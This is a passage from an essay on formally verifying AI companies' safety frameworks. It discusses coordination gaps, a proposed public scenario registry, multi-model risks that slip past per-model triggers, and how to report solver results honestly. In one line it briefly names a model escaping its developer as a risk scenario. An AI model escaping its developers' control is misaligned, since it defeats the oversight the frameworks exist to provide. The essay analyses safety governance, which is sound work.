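Mengesha considers this part of a wider "coordination gap". Companies' policies focus on preventing disasters and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Each company also sets separate triggers for each type of danger. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers for mixed cases, such as a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories, or a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself.

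Uncertainty about what others will do makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position if they disagree about how much risk is unacceptable and can't see how their rivals plan to respond.

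Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for the same set of scenarios, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps. Companies might also have to post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act.

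Standardised plans would give a solver some of the shared vocabulary that current frameworks lack. Mengesha also wants companies to disclose how they would decide what to do after a warning sign, but this may be the part they are least willing to reveal. A vague statement such as "we will respond appropriately" would add almost nothing to the encoding.

A joint encoding can still omit a danger. Kasirzadeh points out that several models could together pose a catastrophic risk even if each is below the threshold. Most triggers apply to one model at a time:

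- for all models *m*: dangerous(*m*) → safeguarded(*m*)

If an attacker uses one harmless model to plan an attack and another to write the code, no company has broken a rule that applies to each model separately. The person encoding the rule can add a predicate for dangerous pairs of models, but only after thinking of this possibility. Someone would also have to test the pairs, and 100 models form 4,950 of them.

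### What "formally checked" should mean

A company that announces "We have formally verified our safety framework" may have shown only that a solver found no conflicts in one translation of one version of the text. A policy consisting of the single promise "We will publish a report every January" would pass the same test. Passing doesn't show that the framework is adequate, although many readers would conclude from the announcement that it is, or even that the company's models are safe.

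A company that suggests a consistency check has shown its models to be safe could do harm if the claim makes regulators or customers less careful. It might also face legal trouble under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

A more honest announcement could read like this:

> An outside analyst encoded version 5 of our framework and published the encoding. Our drafters confirmed its answers to 40 test cases. The analyst searched for situations where our duties conflict and found none, assuming evaluations take at most 30 days. The encoding includes 23 judgements, and we make 21 of them ourselves.

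Each detail in the announcement lets readers question the result. The version number matters because the result applies only to that version, and an amendment can introduce a conflict. The test cases give some protection against translation errors. Someone with experience in evaluations might know that they often take longer than 30 days. Readers can also see that the analyst searched only for conflicts, so the framework could still have gaps. If the solver had run out of time on a query, the company would have needed to report the result as "unknown" rather than count it as a pass.

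The last figure may be the most informative, because if a company makes 21 of the 23 judgements itself, the absence of conflicts depends little on anything outsiders can observe. Even if outsiders made all 23, the check wouldn't show that the thresholds were low enough, the tests were valid or the company had kept its promises.

Readers have more reason to trust a reported defect than a clean result, because a solver that finds a conflict gives an example that anyone can compare with the original text in a few minutes. To accept a clean result, they have to trust the whole encoding, including that the encoder left out nothing important.
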